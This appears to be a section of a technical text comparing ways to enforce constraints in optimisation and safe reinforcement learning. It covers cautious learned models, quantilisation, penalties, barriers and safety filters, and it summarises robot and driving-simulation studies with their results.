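A cautious model has a margin built into its predictions. One way to train it is to penalise underestimates of the constraint value more heavily than overestimates. Suppose similar solutions have constraint values spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, 0. If the model instead minimises absolute error, with underestimates weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates, it predicts 0.08, because 90% of the values are below it.

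This type of training does not guarantee that the returned solution is safe. Thind and colleagues used models trained this way and, without a margin, found violation rates of a third to a half.

Ma and Zhao found that the same training method can give different results when they trained two cautious models on the same task with identical settings. The models overrated 9.0% and 11.6% of random candidates. The first performed well when picking the best candidates, but the second overrated 30% of the candidates it picked from pools of 100. Cautious training can also lead the optimiser to reject good solutions that differ from the data, so it may worsen performance without making the result safe.

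### Limiting the search

Stopping a search early makes it less likely to exploit an error, as in the earlier bridge example, where screening fewer candidates reduced the chance of an unsafe choice. But a smaller search may also miss the best safe design.

It is also hard to know when to stop the search. If a search on the x² example starts at x = 0.6 and increases x by 0.1 at each step, it reaches the true limit after four steps. The fifth step breaks the constraint, but the learned model predicts that it is feasible and the objective continues to improve, so only evaluating the true constraint would show that the search had gone too far.

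Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how selective the search can be. A quantiliser picks at random from the top share q of candidates from a trusted source, instead of returning the best one. If a fraction r of all the source's candidates are infeasible, the chance of picking an infeasible one is at most r/q. For example, if 0.1% of an engineer's usual designs are unsafe, a random choice from the top tenth is unsafe at most 1% of the time. This holds for any objective, because even if all the unsafe designs are in the top tenth, they make up only 1% of it.

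Quantilisation would reduce the violations in Thind and colleagues' counterexample. If the objective is to maximise u + v, the highest-scoring 5% of the points that the tightened constraint accepts are the infeasible ones, so an ordinary optimiser always returns an infeasible point. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the top half does so 10% of the time, and one that chooses from the top tenth does so 50% of the time. But the average score in the top half is only 0.8, compared with 1 for the best feasible point.

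The method needs a source of candidates with a known, low rate of violations, which may not exist for a new kind of design. Its limit on the chance of a violation applies to a single random choice. If a user makes ten choices and keeps the one with the best score, that chance can be almost ten times as high.

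## The four approaches compared

Suppose the true limit in the running example is x ≤ 1, but someone sets it at 1.1 by mistake. The table shows each method's answer under both limits. The best objective value under the true limit is 1.

| Method | Answer, limit at 1 | Answer, limit at 1.1 | Objective, limit at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty, weight 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| Safety filter, robot driving towards the limit | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1.1 | Approaches 0.81 |
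| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 1.1 | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| Logarithmic barrier, weight 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

A solver with a learned constraint that puts the limit at 1.1 would also return 1.1. A Lagrangian loop with small steps would return 1.1 too, and its multiplier would settle at 1.8.

The barrier method has the smallest violation only because its solution stops short of whatever limit it enforces. Reducing the barrier weight to 0.01, which normally improves the answer, moves the solution from 1.05 to 1.09. A weight of 0.2 would put the solution at exactly 1, but choosing it for that reason would require knowing the size of the error in the limit. If the limit were correct, the same weight would give a solution of 0.91 and an objective value of 1.19.

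Whether the robot passes the true limit despite the filter depends on how long it runs. If the robot starts at 0, proposes a speed of 1 and has a filter with a gain of 2, it passes the limit after about 1.4 seconds, so a shorter test would not reveal the violation.

The quadratic penalty returns 1.1 even when the limit is correct, so a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the error comes from the limit or from how it is enforced. With the wrong limit, raising the penalty weight to 99 only lowers the answer from 1.19 to 1.11.

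### Guarantees and what they require

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods for training safe policies by the strength of their guarantees. Soft-constraint methods, such as reward penalties and cost budgets, need no model of the system because the policy learns about safety from experience. They allow violations during training and give no formal guarantee afterwards. Probabilistic methods estimate how likely an action is to be safe, so they occasionally allow an unsafe one. A hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, including under disturbances.

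The four approaches differ in similar ways. Each guarantee in the table applies to the stated constraint, which may not be the true one.

| Approach | Guarantee | What it needs | When violations occur | Loss on the objective | As search grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty function | None in general; the limit holds at the answer if the penalty is exact and the solver finds the optimum | A measure of violation and a suitable weight | During the search, and in the answer if the weight is too low | Small if the weight suits the problem | It finds any point where the gain exceeds the penalty |
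| Learned model | None alone; a probability if calibration or an audit supports it | Records of past solutions and outcomes | In use, and in any experiments that add data | Whatever the margin and validity domain exclude | It is more likely to find lenient errors |
| Safety filter | The limit holds at every step | An accurate model, state measurement and safe set | In training and use, if any of these is wrong | None in the long run for a perfect filter; possibly the whole task for a cautious one | It presses on the filter's boundary more often |
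| Constrained reinforcement learning | Mean cost stays within budget, if training succeeds | A cost signal, a budget and many trial runs | In training, and in single runs during use | Depends on the budget and tuning | It uses the whole budget, perhaps in a few very costly runs |

Some guarantees depend on a narrow definition of safety. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others. A self-driving car could meet this standard and still be in a serious crash.

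A budget also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Turning Safety into Competence* points out that a robot may stay within its budget against the opponents it met in training but exceed it against a new one.

### Three filters with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a policy's actions safe. Suppose a robot can choose any speed from −2 to 2, only speeds from −1 to 1 are safe, and the policy proposes 1.5:

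- Projection changes the proposal to the nearest safe speed, 1.
- Replacement substitutes a random safe speed or a fixed fallback, such as 0.
- Masking shrinks the whole range of proposals to fit the safe range, so 1.5 becomes 0.75. It also changes 0.5, which was already safe, to 0.25.

The researchers tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). They trained policies with five standard learning algorithms and repeated each configuration ten times. All three methods used the same safe set.

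None of the three methods violated the constraint. The unfiltered policies violated it during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Of the three methods, replacement had the highest average reward on the quadrotor and relied least on the safety mechanism.

Projection probably did worse partly because it puts the action on the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often left few safe actions at the next step, and that small rounding errors could leave the projection problem with no solution. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary instead.

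The policies did best when they received a reward penalty each time the filter intervened. With this penalty, policies using either replacement or projection earned more reward on average on the quadrotor than the unfiltered policies did. Training the policy instead as if it had proposed the corrected action improved projection on average but made replacement worse.

The comparison by Krasowski and colleagues put masking at a disadvantage because the version they used requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude safe actions. The unfiltered policies were at a larger disadvantage because they had no access to the safe set, which the researchers had computed from a model. The study included no method with a cost budget, so it can help readers choose between types of filter but not between a filter and constrained reinforcement learning.

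### Filters and budgets on driving tasks

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares filters with CPO on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, a simulated car has to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward by driving quickly around a circle inside the wall.

Two of the four approaches train a policy with the SAC algorithm and a filter. The rollout filter simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a safe stop. The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the action is safe. The other two approaches, included for comparison, are CPO and plain SAC with episodes that end at the first violation. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

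The rollout filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some because its network was only approximate, but it had fewer than CPO or plain SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle. Both filtered methods matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones.

Unlike CPO, the rollout filter could test every action in a simulator and was given in advance the information that a stationary car was safe. CPO had to learn what was dangerous from the costs it incurred. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, not the separate training of the fallback policy and the value network. CPO is designed to limit the average cost, so counting every violation holds it to a stricter standard than the one it was designed to meet.

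CPO's lower returns may have had little to do with its constraint. Plain SAC also converged within the allotted steps, which suggests that the SAC algorithm learned faster. When Oh and colleagues ran CPO until it converged, its return on Goal matched that of the other methods. On Circle, it matched plain SAC and the value-based filter but remained below the rollout filter.

Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the best return a safe policy can achieve in the long run. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy remains available. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the filtered policy cannot gain by breaking the constraint. The proof assumes that the filter knows the largest possible safe set and that the system starts inside it. The theorem would still apply to a filter that perfectly enforced the wrong limit, such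 as x ≤ 1.1 when the true limit is 1, even if every run ended above 1.

### Penalties, budgets and filters in a robot game

*Turning Safety into Competence* compares more of the approaches on one task. Two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

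One method used a learned filter during both training and play. Four others trained without the filter, using a reward penalty, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or early termination, which ends a training episode at the first violation. These four policies were then tested again with the same learned filter added. Each method had five training runs and played 31,200 games.

| Training method | Wins, no filter (%) | Safe games, no filter (%) | Wins, filter added (%) | Safe games, filter added (%) |
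|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 89.2 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 44.6 | 91.5 |
| Learned filter throughout | – | – | 76.5 | 90.0 |

Adding the filter after training made all four policies safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The policy trained with the filter won far more often, although it was no safer than PPO-Lagrangian with the filter added. The researchers explain that the other policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's frequent corrections disrupted their play.

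In a second game, one robot attacked and the other defended. Adding the filter lowered the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its rate of safe games stayed close to 70%. For PPO-Lagrangian, adding the filter raised the rate of safe games from 67.6% to 75.7% but lowered the win rate from 63.0% to 49.5%. The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%.

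These results are stronger evidence for training a policy with its filter than for using filters instead of budgets. The winning method had an extra training stage in which the filter learned to protect the robot from a simulated adversary. The other policies followed the same task-training schedule but could not adapt to the filter. Even the winning method had a violation in about one game in ten.

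The researchers also tested each method on a real robot against a human, with ten trials in each role. As the attacker, the robot with the filter reached the target line in 70% of trials and was safe in 80%. PPO-Lagrangian scored 20% on both measures, and CPO had a violation in every trial. As the defender, CPO had no violations but also no successes, because it moved across the field without challenging the human. The four other methods had no filter in these trials, so the comparison favoured the filtered robot.

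The navigation test by Yang and colleagues was fairer in one respect, because the filter and the penalty used the same exact formula for the distance to obstacles and walls. The filtered policy succeeded more often, but its filter could still use the formula during the test, while the penalised policy could use only what it had learned.

### Combined methods and shared faults

Putting a trained policy behind a filter works best when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the policy proposes a violation in 10% of runs and the filter misses one in 20 violations. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of runs break the constraint. But if the true limit is 1 and both the policy's training and the filter use 1.1, the filter passes every violation between 1 and 1.1.

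The two may also share measurements. In the robot game, the policy and the filter received the same description of the robots' positions and movements. If the tracking system had placed the opponent half a metre too far away, both would have treated a dangerous approach as safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers therefore have to verify the perception system as well as the filter.

A shared model causes similar problems. If a simulator gives a robot better grip than the real floor does, a policy and a filter trained in that simulator may both brake too late. With a learned constraint, a second check can be redundant. If a solver finds a drug regimen that a toxicity model accepts, the regimen will always pass a second check with the same model.

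A policy trained with a filter can also learn to exploit the filter's errors. Suppose a robot can take any of ten corridors, and in one of them the filter wrongly permits a dangerous shortcut. A policy that chose corridors at random would reach the shortcut on one trip in ten, while one trained with the filter to minimise travel time would learn to take it on every trip.

The robot game shows no clear sign of this. In the first game, the policy trained with the filter was about as safe as the safest policy given the filter later, and in the second it was the safest by more than ten percentage points. But these safety rates come from a simulator, so they would not reveal an error shared by the simulator and the filter.

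A learned filter can also inherit the weaknesses of the method used to train it. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter whose safety depends on a maximum penalty weight set during training. Cutting that maximum to a quarter of its value made the system less safe, so designers who use the filter must still choose a suitable weight.

*FAITH* normally trains the policy and the filter together. When the policy did not train through the filter, its return fell and safety declined slightly. *FAITH* suggests that the policy's unsafe proposals may have filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn. The finished filter could also protect a new policy. With the filter held fixed, newly trained PPO policies had safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments.

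A second layer protects better against a misplaced limit if it uses separate information. Suppose two teams estimate the limit in the running example independently, and each is equally likely to set it too high or too low. One estimate is too lenient half the time, but the stricter of the two is too lenient only a quarter of the time. However, enforcing the stricter estimate makes the limit too strict the other three quarters of the time. As with an ensemble, the second estimate may not help if both teams rely on the same faulty data.
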